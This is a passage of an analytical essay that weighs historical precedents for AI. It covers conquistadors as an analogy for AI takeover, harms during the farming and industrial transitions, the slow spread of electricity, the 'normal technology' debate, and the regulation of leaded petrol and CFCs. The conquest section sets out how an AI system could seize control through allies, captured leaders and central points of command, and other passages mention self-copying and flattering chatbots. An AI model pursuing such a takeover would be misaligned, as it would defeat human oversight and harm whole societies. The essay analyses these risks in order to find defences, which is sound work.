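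If the number of copies doubled every day and people could delete only a fixed number, a tenfold increase in that number would give them about three more days. The sensible precautions are therefore ones that people take before the copying starts: testing for these skills before release, checking who rents large amounts of computing power, and agreeing on who may shut down which machines. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, needs the same care because the developer can't recall them, even though people do the copying rather than the model itself.

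### The argument from conquest

The other argument needs no epidemic of software. It starts from a few Spaniards who gained control of societies thousands of times their number. In an essay from 2020, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo discusses Cortés and Pizarro together with Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. The economist James Miller's catalogue of precedents, published in January 2026, uses the same cases. (It also contains the comparison with Aboriginal Australians.) The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

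1. Small forces have overthrown large states.
2. Their advantage lay partly in knowledge and coordination, and their weapons alone don't explain it.
3. An AI system could have a larger advantage of that kind over people.
4. So an AI system could take control of a society while starting with few resources of its own.

Most of the figures below come from Kokotajlo, who says that he isn't a historian.

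| | Cortés in Mexico, 1519–1521 | Pizarro in Peru, from 1532 | Afonso in the Indian Ocean, 1506–1513 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European force | About 500 at first, 1,000 at the end | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Local allies | 80,000–200,000 in the final assault | Some Inca generals and their forces | Yes, and crucial |
| Epidemic | Smallpox from 1520 | Before he arrived | No part in his success |
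| Civil war | Revolt by subject and rival cities | Yes, just ending | No part in his success |
| What he took | An empire | A larger empire | Strategic ports |

Cortés reached the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, a city of over 200,000 people, and took the emperor hostage in his own palace. Spanish authorities sent a larger force to arrest Cortés for acting without permission, but he defeated it and recruited the survivors. The city then rose against him. He fled with heavy losses, allied with the rival city of Tlaxcala, and returned in 1521 to capture the capital. Pizarro persuaded the Inca emperor Atahualpa to meet him, ambushed his retinue and took him prisoner. Pizarro gave orders through Atahualpa for months before killing him.

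### Allies, epidemics and civil war

The first premise is true only if "small force" means the Spaniards alone. In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, they were at most about one in 80 of the soldiers on their side. The Tlaxcalans were old enemies of the Aztecs with their own reasons to fight, so one could just as well call the conquest a war between Mexican states that left the Spanish in control.

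Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, accepts this and builds his account on it. He describes takeover as a diplomatic process in which someone persuades people to obey, wins a battle with their help, gains allies from the victory and uses them in the next battle. On this view, an AI system might also take over by gaining allies, advising one side in a conflict until it ruled that side. This is a good reply, but it changes what the precedent is about, because a takeover of this kind needs many people who expect to gain from helping, and others can see them and try to change their minds.

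The conquest also took longer than the short version suggests. A commenter on the talk, citing Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, pointed out that the Spanish left most local rulers in place for years and governed through them. In Peru they were still putting down rebellions decades after Atahualpa's death, and they did not have complete control until 1572.

Epidemics are the main objection to the second premise. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 with the force sent to arrest Cortés. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* says that it killed 5 to 8 million people within six months, and that the loss of leaders, including the new emperor Cuitláhuac, allowed a quick conquest. In Peru, smallpox reportedly killed 30 to 50 per cent of people in the late 1520s. It may also have caused the civil war between two brothers that broke out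 after the emperor and his chosen heir died, perhaps of smallpox. The war had barely ended when Pizarro arrived.

Kokotajlo answers that Cortés had already taken one emperor hostage before smallpox arrived, that the disease also killed his allies, and that he still had to fight his way into the city against a huge army. He adds that the Spanish faced odds of thousands to one, so even an epidemic that cut an empire's strength by 90 per cent would have left odds of hundreds to one. Critics reply that a state which has lost most of its people and commanders may hardly function, so its strength falls by much more than its population. This persuaded Kokotajlo for a while, and he limited his conclusion to times of chaos, but he withdrew the limit after reading three long histories of the conquests.

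He also points to Afonso, who succeeded without plague or civil war against opponents who sometimes had more cannon than he did. But Afonso was taking harbours, not trying to overthrow an empire. A fleet can supply and defend a harbour from the sea, and Portuguese ships were better than those of his enemies. So a large state fell only in the two cases where an epidemic struck before or during the war. Three examples are too few to separate the causes, but they give little support to the claim that skill and moderately better weapons are enough.

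Commenters also disagree about how much better the Spanish weapons were. In his talk, Kokotajlo notes that Spanish guns took about two minutes to reload and that many soldiers swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour. Other commenters stress that Inca armies had no time to learn how to stop cavalry, and one cites a military historian who puts Native American weapons thousands of years behind those of Eurasian farming societies.

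Kokotajlo is more persuasive when he argues that experience helped the Spanish. He doubts that 500 local warriors with all of Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, and Pizarro copied Cortés's method of capturing the ruler. Atahualpa had never dealt with people like the Spanish. This gave them a real advantage in knowledge, although Kokotajlo calls his account of it a non-expert guess, and nobody has measured how much it contributed to the conquests.

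Miller's third premise is that a superintelligent system would have a far larger lead in foresight and planning than Cortés had. That would be true almost by definition if such a system existed, but the conquests are not evidence that anyone will build one or that it would want power. The conquistadors had crossed an ocean to get rich, and an AI system might have no comparable motive. They could also eat local food, whereas an AI system would depend on people for electricity and chips until it had some other way to get them. However, the Spanish won while fighting and betraying one another, so rivalry between AI systems might not protect people.

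### Possibility without a probability

The conquests do refute the common belief that a group must start out stronger than everyone else combined to take over. Kokotajlo was arguing against people who reasoned this way about an AI system that starts out in one laboratory, and a single counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim. The objections about allies and disease don't change this, because Cortés's own men never outnumbered or outgunned the rest of Mexico before Tenochtitlan fell.

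Estimating a probability would also require counting the expeditions that failed. When someone asked about these, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little, and starved or otherwise died. He also argues that he didn't pick only the successes, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell. That is a fair point about those two empires, but it leaves open which cases belong in the reference class.

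Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for small samples, estimates the chance of another success as $(s+1)/(n+2)$ after $s$ successes in $n$ attempts. Counting only attacks on great American empires gives two successes in two attempts and an estimate of 75 per cent. Adding a dozen failed expeditions gives two successes in 14 attempts and an estimate of about 19 per cent. Neither figure is evidence about AI, and neither means much even for the sixteenth century, because the formula assumes independent attempts, and Pizarro had Cortés's example to follow and was helped by the same diseases.

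Miller's catalogue has this problem on a larger scale. It lists thirteen ways that superintelligence could go wrong and gives precedents for each, including the Norman knights, the Bolsheviks, the British East India Company, cancer and Sam Altman's return to OpenAI five days after its board dismissed him. The variety is useful because it suggests that capturing a few key positions can work in very different settings. But nearly all the takeover attempts it cites succeeded. The catalogue has no comparable list of failed coups, bankrupt trading companies and executives who were never reinstated, so a reader can't tell whether such attempts usually work.

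The cases are more useful for finding weak points. Capturing Atahualpa paralysed his army because so many orders had to come from him. That is a reason to make sure that no single official, account or AI system can give orders to everything else. Cortés needed allies from cities whose people hated their rulers, so a government that wants to know where an AI system might find allies could start by looking at who would gain most from obeying it.

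Knowledge also spreads to defenders. In the 1850s, Japan faced Western warships with far better guns than its own and kept its independence, helped by leaders who knew how China had fared against Britain. When the Spanish captured Atahualpa, he apparently did not know that they had seized the Aztec emperor thirteen years before. People today can read about both captures, though that will help them less if an AI takeover looks nothing like them.

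## Long-run gains and the harm done during the transition

The diseases that crossed the Atlantic brought nothing good to the people they reached. Farming and industrial machinery are harder to judge, because most people today are far better off for them, but many of those who lived through their arrival were not. People who find history reassuring about AI often run together three claims about such technologies:

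- The technology raised welfare in the long run.
- It raised the welfare of the people who lived through its arrival.
- It did this without deliberate reform.

Almost nobody disputes the long-run gains from farming and industry. But people deciding what to do about AI will live through its arrival, so they need to know about the other two claims, for which the evidence is much weaker.

### The health of the first farmers

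People in the Middle East began to farm more than 10,000 years ago. They left no written account, so archaeologists study their bones and teeth. Children who eat badly or are often ill grow into shorter adults, and their teeth keep grooves from the times when growth stopped. Starchy food causes cavities. In 1984 Mark Cohen and George Armelagos collected such studies from around the world in *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture*. In most of the regions covered, health got worse as people took up farming.

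Height is hard to interpret because the farmers who spread across Europe descended largely from Anatolian migrants, who may have had genes for being shorter. Marciniak and colleagues (2022) tried to account for this by predicting the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans from their DNA and comparing them with the heights estimated from their bones. Relative to hunter-gatherers, early farmers were 3.8 centimetres shorter than predicted, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time. With a fuller adjustment for ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.8 centimetres, and the probability rose to about 12 per cent. These results support the older view, but not conclusively.

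The grooves in teeth are ambiguous for another reason. An infection that kills a child quickly leaves no mark on the skeleton, while a child who survives one carries the grooves for life. A population with more damaged teeth may therefore have been better at keeping sick children alive. James Wood and colleagues pointed this out in 1992, and archaeologists still argue about how much of the apparent decline in health it explains.

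*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* claims that farming made health and lifespans much worse for about ten thousand years. The decline was probably shorter in Europe, where Marciniak and colleagues found that heights recovered through the Copper, Bronze and Iron Ages. Even so, the recovery took thousands of years, so the first farmers did not benefit from it.

Farming could spread even if it made people less healthy, because an acre of grain feeds more people than an acre of forest. Once the population had grown, people couldn't go back to foraging, much as Irish labourers on half an acre couldn't go back to oats. They also may not have noticed any decline in their health, since it probably took many generations.

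### What British workers gained, and when

Industrial Britain left much better records. In *The Economics of Technological Change*, Krugman (2026) asks whether workers can lose ground even as their productivity rises, and traces this worry to the early Industrial Revolution. The best-known figures on this come from the economic historian Robert Allen. The last column follows from the other two, because the workers' share of output is the wage divided by output per worker.

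| Period | Output per worker | Real wages | Implied change in workers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% | −23% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% | +17% |

Allen named the first period "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in 1845. Someone who started work in 1780 would have been old or, more likely, dead by the time wages began to rise quickly.

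In Allen's explanation, the new technology needed capital such as mills, machines and cities, and while these were scarce, most of the gains went to the people who owned them. Owners saved part of their profits and built more. By the middle of the century there was enough capital for the new methods, and from then on wages rose at least as fast as productivity. Allen showed that a model of this kind fits the data, though other models might fit too.

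Other historians dispute the wage figures themselves. In 1983 Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated that the real wages of manual workers nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein recalculated wages and prices in 1998 and found that the living standard of the average working-class family rose by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Allen built on Feinstein's figures. Gregory Clark has since argued that wages grew faster. Much of the disagreement is about what workers paid for food, rent and clothing, which surviving records don't show well.

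Wages also leave out the conditions in which people lived. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that life expectancy at birth in Britain's large provincial cities was about 29 years in the 1830s, when the figure for England and Wales as a whole was around 40. British soldiers born in the second quarter of the century were shorter than those born before them. (The soldiers are weaker evidence than they look, because the army relied on volunteers, and if civilian wages improved for strong, healthy men, fewer of them would have enlisted.)

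It is harder to say how much of this machinery caused. Britain was at war with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, its population more than doubled between 1780 and 1840, and tariffs kept bread expensive until 1846. A commenter on *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* points out that deaths had outnumbered births in large cities since Roman times, and that children worked long before there were factories. Without industry, a population growing that fast might have ended up poorer still, as the Irish did. So the early industrial decades were bad for many workers, but nobody can be sure they would have been better without machines.

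The essay also overstates its case in claiming that over a third of the British population worked in a factory in 1840. Textile mills, the main kind of factory, employed about 420,000 people in 1839, less than 2 per cent of the United Kingdom's population. A third is closer to the share of workers employed in all kinds of industry, many of them at home or in small workshops.

### How much of the improvement came from reform

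On Allen's account, wages could have risen without any reform, because savings eventually supplied the missing capital. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson's *Power and Progress* (2023) instead attributes much of the rise to trade unions, wider voting rights and a change in the kinds of technology employers adopted. These explanations are hard to separate because capital, unions and the electorate all grew in the same decades.

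Improvements in urban health depended much more clearly on deliberate action. Households couldn't build a sewer system on their own, and the owners of polluted wells had no reason to close them. Parliament paid attention to London's sewage after the stench from the Thames became unbearable in the summer of 1858, and a national Public Health Act followed in 1875.

Child labour is a similar case. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771, and early laws to protect mill children had almost no means of enforcement. Parliament banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and appointed professional inspectors only in 1833, after two generations of children had worked in the mills. The Industrial Revolution is therefore a poor argument for leaving a technology alone and waiting for the benefits, because some of the benefits came from people who pressed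 for change.

### Why electricity paid off late

People who argue that AI's effects will come slowly usually cite electricity as a precedent. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used electricity's slow spread to explain why computers had raised productivity so little. Thomas Edison's first power stations opened in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the power driving machinery in American factories. Their share reached half only around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged in the decade after that.

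A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long iron shaft under the ceiling. Belts and pulleys carried the motion from the shaft to each machine. The whole shaft had to turn even if only one machine was in use, and a fault could stop an entire floor. Owners built factories with several storeys packed around the shafts, and arranged machines by how much power they needed instead of by the order of the work.

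When factory owners first bought electric motors, many replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts. They saved some fuel but otherwise ran the factory as before. The large gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then put up cheap single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order that materials moved, let in daylight where the belts had been, and shut down one machine without stopping the rest.

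All this took decades because the old factories still worked. Tearing down a sound building to save on belts made no sense until it wore out or the firm needed to expand. Electricity also had to become cheaper, and engineers and architects had to learn to design for it. David calculated that the spread of small motors accounted statistically for about half of the speed-up in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. (This is a correlation across industries, and the ones that bought motors may have been modernising in other ways too.)

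This case only partly passes the transfer test. Factories had to be redesigned before they benefited from electric motors, and this was slow because buildings and equipment were expensive and durable. Offices also have habits and procedures that predate AI, but changing them doesn't require demolishing a building. AI might also help redesign the work around it, which a motor can't do. The case is therefore good evidence that organizations don't benefit from a technology just by buying it, but weaker evidence that the delay will again be 40 years.

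### The argument in "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor made the fullest case for slow effects in April 2025, when the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they do expect AI to transform the economy. Their argument about speed goes roughly like this:

1. AI affects the world when people use it, and use comes at the end of a chain. Researchers invent methods, developers build products from them, early users adopt the products, and organisations and laws then adapt.
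2. Progress in methods says little about how useful the products are.
3. Developers can improve many products only by learning from real use.
4. People and organisations change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous.
5. So the transformative effects will take decades.
6. That leaves time, and many opportunities, for institutions to shape those effects.

Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the chain with programming. The method is a language model, and the product is a code editor built on it. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps for themselves, and adaptation would mean extremely personalised software.

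Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the gap between methods and products with GPT-4, which reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the bar exam. The score is little evidence of whether it can practise law, because the exam tests remembered knowledge, which language models are good at, and leaves out most of what lawyers do. *Lab vs. Life*, a detailed commentary that Narayanan and Kapoor checked in draft, uses a comparison from their essay to explain the role of real use. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human within hours because it could play against itself, whereas self-driving cars have taken two decades because engineers must test each version on real streets before they can improve it.

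Their example of dangerous mistakes is a sepsis prediction tool made by the medical software company Epic. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. After a few failures like that, a hospital has good reason to adopt new tools slowly.

These premises are mostly persuasive for the AI that exists now, but the claim that institutions will adapt if they have decades to do so needs more support. Britain had decades, and its transition still did harm. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that adoption will be slow because institutions have such trouble changing, and note that American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century. This is equally good evidence that protective reform will be slow, since the legislatures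 and regulators that must write the new rules also have trouble changing.

They don't claim that adaptation happens by itself. The guide calls for hard work and painful choices, and describes the normal-technology view as a prescription as well as a prediction. *Lab vs. Life* reduces their case to one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that there is no shortcut to AI general enough to break the pattern of past technologies. The choice is for people to keep supervising AI even when they are tempted to stop.

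### If normal technologies hurt people first

*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* accepts the comparison with electricity and the Industrial Revolution but argues that it is not comforting. It also argues that technologies that change production or coordination do harm first, because they give their first large advantages to people who already have power and can use them at others' expense. Writing, for example, served tax collectors and palace officials long before ordinary people read novels. Vaccines, sanitation, refrigerators and washing machines, by contrast, helped people directly and at once.

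The theory is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The examples beyond farming and industry came from ChatGPT. The author asked it for the five largest technological transformations, then asked whether there was a plausible case that each had done net harm to most of the people it first affected. The author admits that the second question was leading and that a neutral version had produced a list of benefits. The commenter who brought up Roman cities also objects that electricity and the telephone helped the people who were connected almost immediately and did little harm to those who had to wait. Electricity surely affected production, so the theory needs to explain why it did less harm than steam.

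The essay suggests that AI's harmful period might be much shorter than earlier ones, on the grounds that farming's lasted 10,000 years and industry's about 100. Two cases can't establish a trend, and the 10,000-year figure is doubtful. The essay also tentatively offers 2 to 1 odds that, even if things have turned out at least moderately well by 2040, people will widely agree that AI did net harm for a while.

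The reply is better supported in its claim that early benefits are weak evidence of a technology's later effects. Farming first gave people more food and industry first gave them jobs and cheap cloth, and the disease and crowding came later. Someone who judged either by its early years would have been too optimistic, and people who cite AI's small effect on employment so far could be making the same mistake.

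Slow diffusion isn't much protection against harm during a transition. Farming spread across Europe over thousands of years, far more slowly than anyone expects AI to spread, and still seems to have made people shorter. A slow transition helps only if somebody notices the harm and has the power to reduce it.

### If AI doesn't spread slowly

The other main reply comes from *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the fast scenario *AI 2027*. The group expects that within 2 to 10 years AI systems will be building better AI systems in a loop of recursive self-improvement. The resulting models would be so capable that present limits on what AI can do would no longer matter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the version of this argument most relevant to David's factories, in which a capable enough system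 could learn on the job, fit itself to the organisation and remove the obstacles to its own use. If that is right, we can't use productivity figures from today's AI to predict what comes later.

The AI Futures Project also doubts that people are as careful as Narayanan and Kapoor assume. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" after an update that nobody had properly tested. X took it down briefly, and when it returned, millions of people went on asking it factual questions. This doesn't show that a hospital would behave the same way, and Narayanan and Kapoor limited their claim about caution to tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. But a doctor or a civil servant can consult a chatbot on a private phone without permission, so an institution's rules may not slow its staff as much as its managers think.

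*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) largely concedes that institutions will be slow, but attributes this to the institutions rather than to AI. It argues that a technology could spread gradually and still change human life more than anything before it, and that there is no reason to put a technology that emulates thought in the same reference class as electricity. This is a fair objection to the word "normal", but it doesn't answer the practical claim that slow effects leave more time to respond.

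Narayanan and Kapoor have replied several times. In the September 2025 guide, they argue that self-improvement wouldn't remove the main bottlenecks, which are outside the AI system, in laws, organisations and the need for real-world experience. They admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan made that qualification part of his main claim, writing that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. He still denies that any laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), he repeats that the changes will take decades.

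The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Both expect large effects, and both think self-improvement is the development most likely to make a forecast based on history wrong. They disagree about how likely self-improvement is and whether it would overcome obstacles outside the laboratory, and we can't settle either question from the history of electricity.

### How fast AI is spreading

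People can at least measure adoption, but the two sides interpret the measurements in opposite ways. Makrehchi claims that AI has diffused faster and more broadly than any other technology in history, and supporters of this view often point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that deployment isn't diffusion, because people can get access to a product immediately but need time to work out how to use it well. Almost a year after OpenAI released its more powerful "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users were choosing them on any given day.

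They also argued that growth slowed once the curious had tried it, since ChatGPT apparently took another year to go from 100 to 200 million users. That argument now looks weak, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

Their point about intensity of use is stronger. In August 2024 about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. If it made those hours a quarter more productive, total labour productivity would rise by about 0.1 to 0.9 per cent. The same survey found that personal computers had reached only 20 per cent of adults after three years, but computers were expensive and their owners probably used them for hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a survey of adults misses the AI that companies build into their own software, which could account for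 the heaviest use.

Workplace figures are less impressive. The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* reports surveys of employees by Gallup and of firms by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER).

| Measure | Figure | Which side it favours |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users | 800 million, October 2025 | Fast, for access |
| US adults who use generative AI | 40%, August 2024 | Fast, for first use |
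| Share of US working hours in which people use generative AI | 0.5–3.5%, August 2024 | Slow |
| ChatGPT users who choose a "thinking" model on a given day | Under 1%, almost a year after release | Slow |
| US employees whose workplace has integrated AI (Gallup) | 38% in late 2025, almost no change in a quarter | Slow |
| Firms reporting no effect on productivity or employment (NBER) | 80% | Slow |

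Generative AI reached 40 per cent of American adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while electric motors took about 20 years to go from 5 per cent of factory power to half. But the AI figure includes people who only use it to draft an occasional e-mail, while the motor figures measure how much of the work electricity did. AI's share of working hours is a fairer comparison, though still a rough one. In 2024 that share was roughly the same as the motors' share of factory power in 1899, and it has probably risen since.

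The measures of access and first use support people who expect rapid change, while the measures of intensity and results support Narayanan and Kapoor. Even Altman has called the spread of AI through the economy "sort of surprisingly slow". The NBER figure is probably the best evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because it measures results and not just use. But David's account predicts the same figure for firms that have adopted AI without reorganising their work around it, so it doesn't rule out a surge later.

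AI can be used heavily in a field and still be slow to change it, as in medicine. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, based on a prediction he has since withdrawn. Prospect reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had hired 55 per cent more radiologists since 2016.

Some harms, however, can occur before organisations redesign themselves, because a fraudster or a lonely teenager needs only access to the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that AI companions, and the delusions that flattering chatbots seem to encourage in some users, took most observers by surprise. They add that the widely predicted wave of AI election manipulation hasn't arrived. If productivity gains come at the end of their chain and harms of this kind come near the start, an average speed for "AI's effects"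 hides how early the harms arrive. Regulators should track the two separately, and look for harm in usage data rather than wait for it to appear in economic statistics.

### Other precedents for the payoff

Electrification could also be the wrong guide to how large the benefits will be. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, Krugman (2026) calls it a good precedent because it helped economists understand why information technology was slow to bring benefits. But he warns commentators against relying on it so heavily and wants them to give equal weight to two other episodes: the productivity boom after the Second World War, which no radical new technology drove, and the information technology boom of the 1990s and 2000s, which lasted only about ten years.

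The postwar boom suggests that living standards can rise quickly while people improve and spread existing technologies. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on diffusion, but it also means that a future rise in productivity wouldn't prove that AI was the cause. Anyone who expects AI to repeat electrification predicts that its gains will be both late and large. Computers support only the first prediction, because their gains were delayed like electricity's but were smaller.

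The difference matters to the people who lose out early. A government might let workers bear the losses from AI now and plan to compensate them from the growth that follows. If that growth fades after a decade, there will be much less to compensate them with, so it would be safer to fund the compensation from the start.

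## Acting before the harm is known

A government can fund compensation for lost jobs in advance because it knows roughly what kind of loss to expect, but it can't prepare in the same way for a harm that nobody has identified. In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the British scholar David Collingridge argued that while a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to say what they should change. By the time they know, firms and households depend on the technology, which makes it hard to change.

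Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people who cite this dilemma seldom engage with the rest of Collingridge's work. He recommended keeping several technical options open, building systems from many small units instead of a few huge ones, and preferring designs that still work tolerably when a forecast is wrong. All of these make it easier to change course late, so less depends on early foresight.

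The dilemma is also more severe for some technologies than for others. Collingridge thought nuclear power was the worst case, but *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, counts it as a success, along with civil aviation, because operators built in several layers of protection before anyone fully understood the risks. The article finds that regulators usually cope when a new product does harm in a familiar way, but struggle when it does harm in a previously unknown way. It also predicts problems with loosely defined technologies, and lists AI among them.

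Two products that the American chemist Thomas Midgley helped to develop don't fit this pattern well. People have known since Roman times that lead is poisonous, but leaded petrol stayed on sale for most of a century. Scientists first worked out how chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) do harm in 1974, and within about 15 years most governments had agreed to limit them.

### Leaded petrol

Midgley worked for General Motors, which wanted to prevent engine knock, in which fuel ignites too early and damages the engine. In 1921 he found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped the knocking. According to Changing Lanes, he had already shown that ethanol would also work, but General Motors couldn't patent ethanol.

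The additive soon poisoned the people who made it. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* reports that at the Bayway refinery in New Jersey, 80 per cent of the affected workers had convulsions and five died. About 15 production workers were put in straitjackets in 1924, according to slides from CCCEP (2015), a British research centre on climate economics.

The makers briefly stopped production, and on 20 May 1925 the US Public Health Service held a one-day hearing. A month earlier the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson had predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens", as *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* recounts. After the hearing, a government committee examined 252 drivers, garage workers and other men in Ohio over several months.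 It found no good grounds for a ban but warned that wider use over a longer time might give different results. It also asked for further public studies, which the government never carried out.

Industry did most of the research instead. Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist who worked for the lead additive's makers, dominated the field for about four decades and held that critics had to prove harm before anyone restricted the product. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) describes how companies financed supportive scientists as leaded petrol became more profitable. Collingridge's dilemma assumes that people learn about a technology's effects as they use it, but they learned very little about leaded petrol's effects for 40 years because those best placed to discover the harm had a financial interest in not finding it.

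Japan was the first country to regulate lead in petrol, according to the Oxford Lead Symposium. In February 1972 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits on health grounds, reasoning that the law didn't require irrefutable evidence. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* reports that the official who wrote the proposal had trouble finding scientists who would support it in public. Carmakers needed unleaded petrol anyway, because lead ruins the platinum in catalytic converters. The industry challenged the EPA's 1973 rules in court and lost. From 1976, national surveys found that the lead in Americans' blood fell along with the lead in their petrol, according to *Lead in petrol* (1990). The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Europe phased it out between 1998 and 2005, according to Needleman and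 Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

Midgley's team developed CFCs for refrigerators in 1928. The new chemicals replaced gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could injure or kill people when they leaked. CFCs don't burn and are barely toxic, so by the tests of the time they were much safer.

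In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that this stability was the problem. CFCs last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off their chlorine atoms. The chlorine then destroys ozone, which shields people from the radiation that causes skin cancer:

$$\text{Cl} + \text{O}_3 \rightarrow \text{ClO} + \text{O}_2 \qquad \text{ClO} + \text{O} \rightarrow \text{Cl} + \text{O}_2$$

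The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so a single one can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. Producers then argued for years that the theory that CFCs destroy ozone was unproven. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly a third. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them only to halve CFC use by about the end of the century. They later tightened it to end production in rich countries by 1996 and elsewhere by 2010, with small exceptions.

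Recovery is slow because CFCs stay in the air for decades. The UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022 projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. In 2018 scientists detected new emissions of one banned CFC. They later traced much of them to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell again.

### Why the response to CFCs was faster

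| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | 1923 | About 1930 |
| Scientists' public warning | 1925 | 1974 |
| First lasting US limit | 1973 | 1978 |
| Years from warning to limit | 48 | 4 |
| Years from first sale to limit | 50 | About 48 |

Governments limited CFCs much sooner after the warning than they limited leaded gasoline, but not much sooner after the first sale. Both limits date from the 1970s, when the United States had an environmental agency with legal powers that the Public Health Service had lacked in 1925. Some of the difference in response is therefore probably due to when the warnings came rather than to the products themselves.

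One of the four other reasons people usually give for the success with CFCs is that the harm was easy to measure. Instruments can measure the ozone overhead as a single number, but lead lowers the IQ of millions of children by a few points each, which only shows up in statistics. The British scientists could recognise the Antarctic loss because they had been taking readings at the same station since the 1950s, for reasons unrelated to CFCs.

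Another explanation is that CFCs had few producers, so negotiators had few companies to persuade. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. But the Ethyl Corporation, part-owned by General Motors, had the American market for lead additives almost to itself for about two decades, which made it easier for one side to pay for the research. The number of producers therefore can't explain much of the difference between the two cases.

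Substitutes explain more of the difference between leaded petrol and CFCs, though leaded petrol also had one in ethanol. General Motors could not have made much money from ethanol, but CFC makers could develop and sell the replacements for their own products, so a ban gave them a new market. The important factor seems to be whether existing producers can profit from the substitute.

The last reason is that the protocol barred its members from buying CFCs from non-members and restricted exports to them, so a country that refused to join risked losing suppliers and customers. These trade rules helped the treaty reach nearly every country, but they can't explain why the United States acted on its own in 1978. With only two cases and at least five differences between them, nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

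The advice about measurement is the easiest to apply to AI. Governments could start recording now how well students write, or how accurately doctors read scans, without AI, before everyone uses it for these tasks. Those records would be useful whichever harms turn up.

### How often early warnings are wrong

In 2001 and 2013, the European Environment Agency published two large collections of case studies on hazards such as leaded petrol, CFCs and asbestos. Their main finding is that governments usually had credible warnings many years before they acted. The second, *Late lessons from early warnings*, has a chapter on false alarms by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner. They examined 88 cases that people had cited as false alarms and judged only four to be real ones: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight in the southern United States. The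 swine flu campaign vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and the vaccine probably gave several hundred of them a paralysing illness.

The obvious objection is that the editors mostly chose products that had turned out to be harmful. A collection like that can show that ignoring a warning may be disastrous, but not what share of warnings are right. (TechCentral.ie's list of fears that never came true has the opposite bias.)

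Hansen and Tickner judged caution to be mistaken in four of 88 cases, but they put many of the others in categories such as "still undecided" or "never led to regulation". Caution wasn't necessarily right in the other 84, so four out of 88 isn't an error rate. A ban can also prevent people from collecting the evidence that would show it was unnecessary, so such a case might stay undecided forever.

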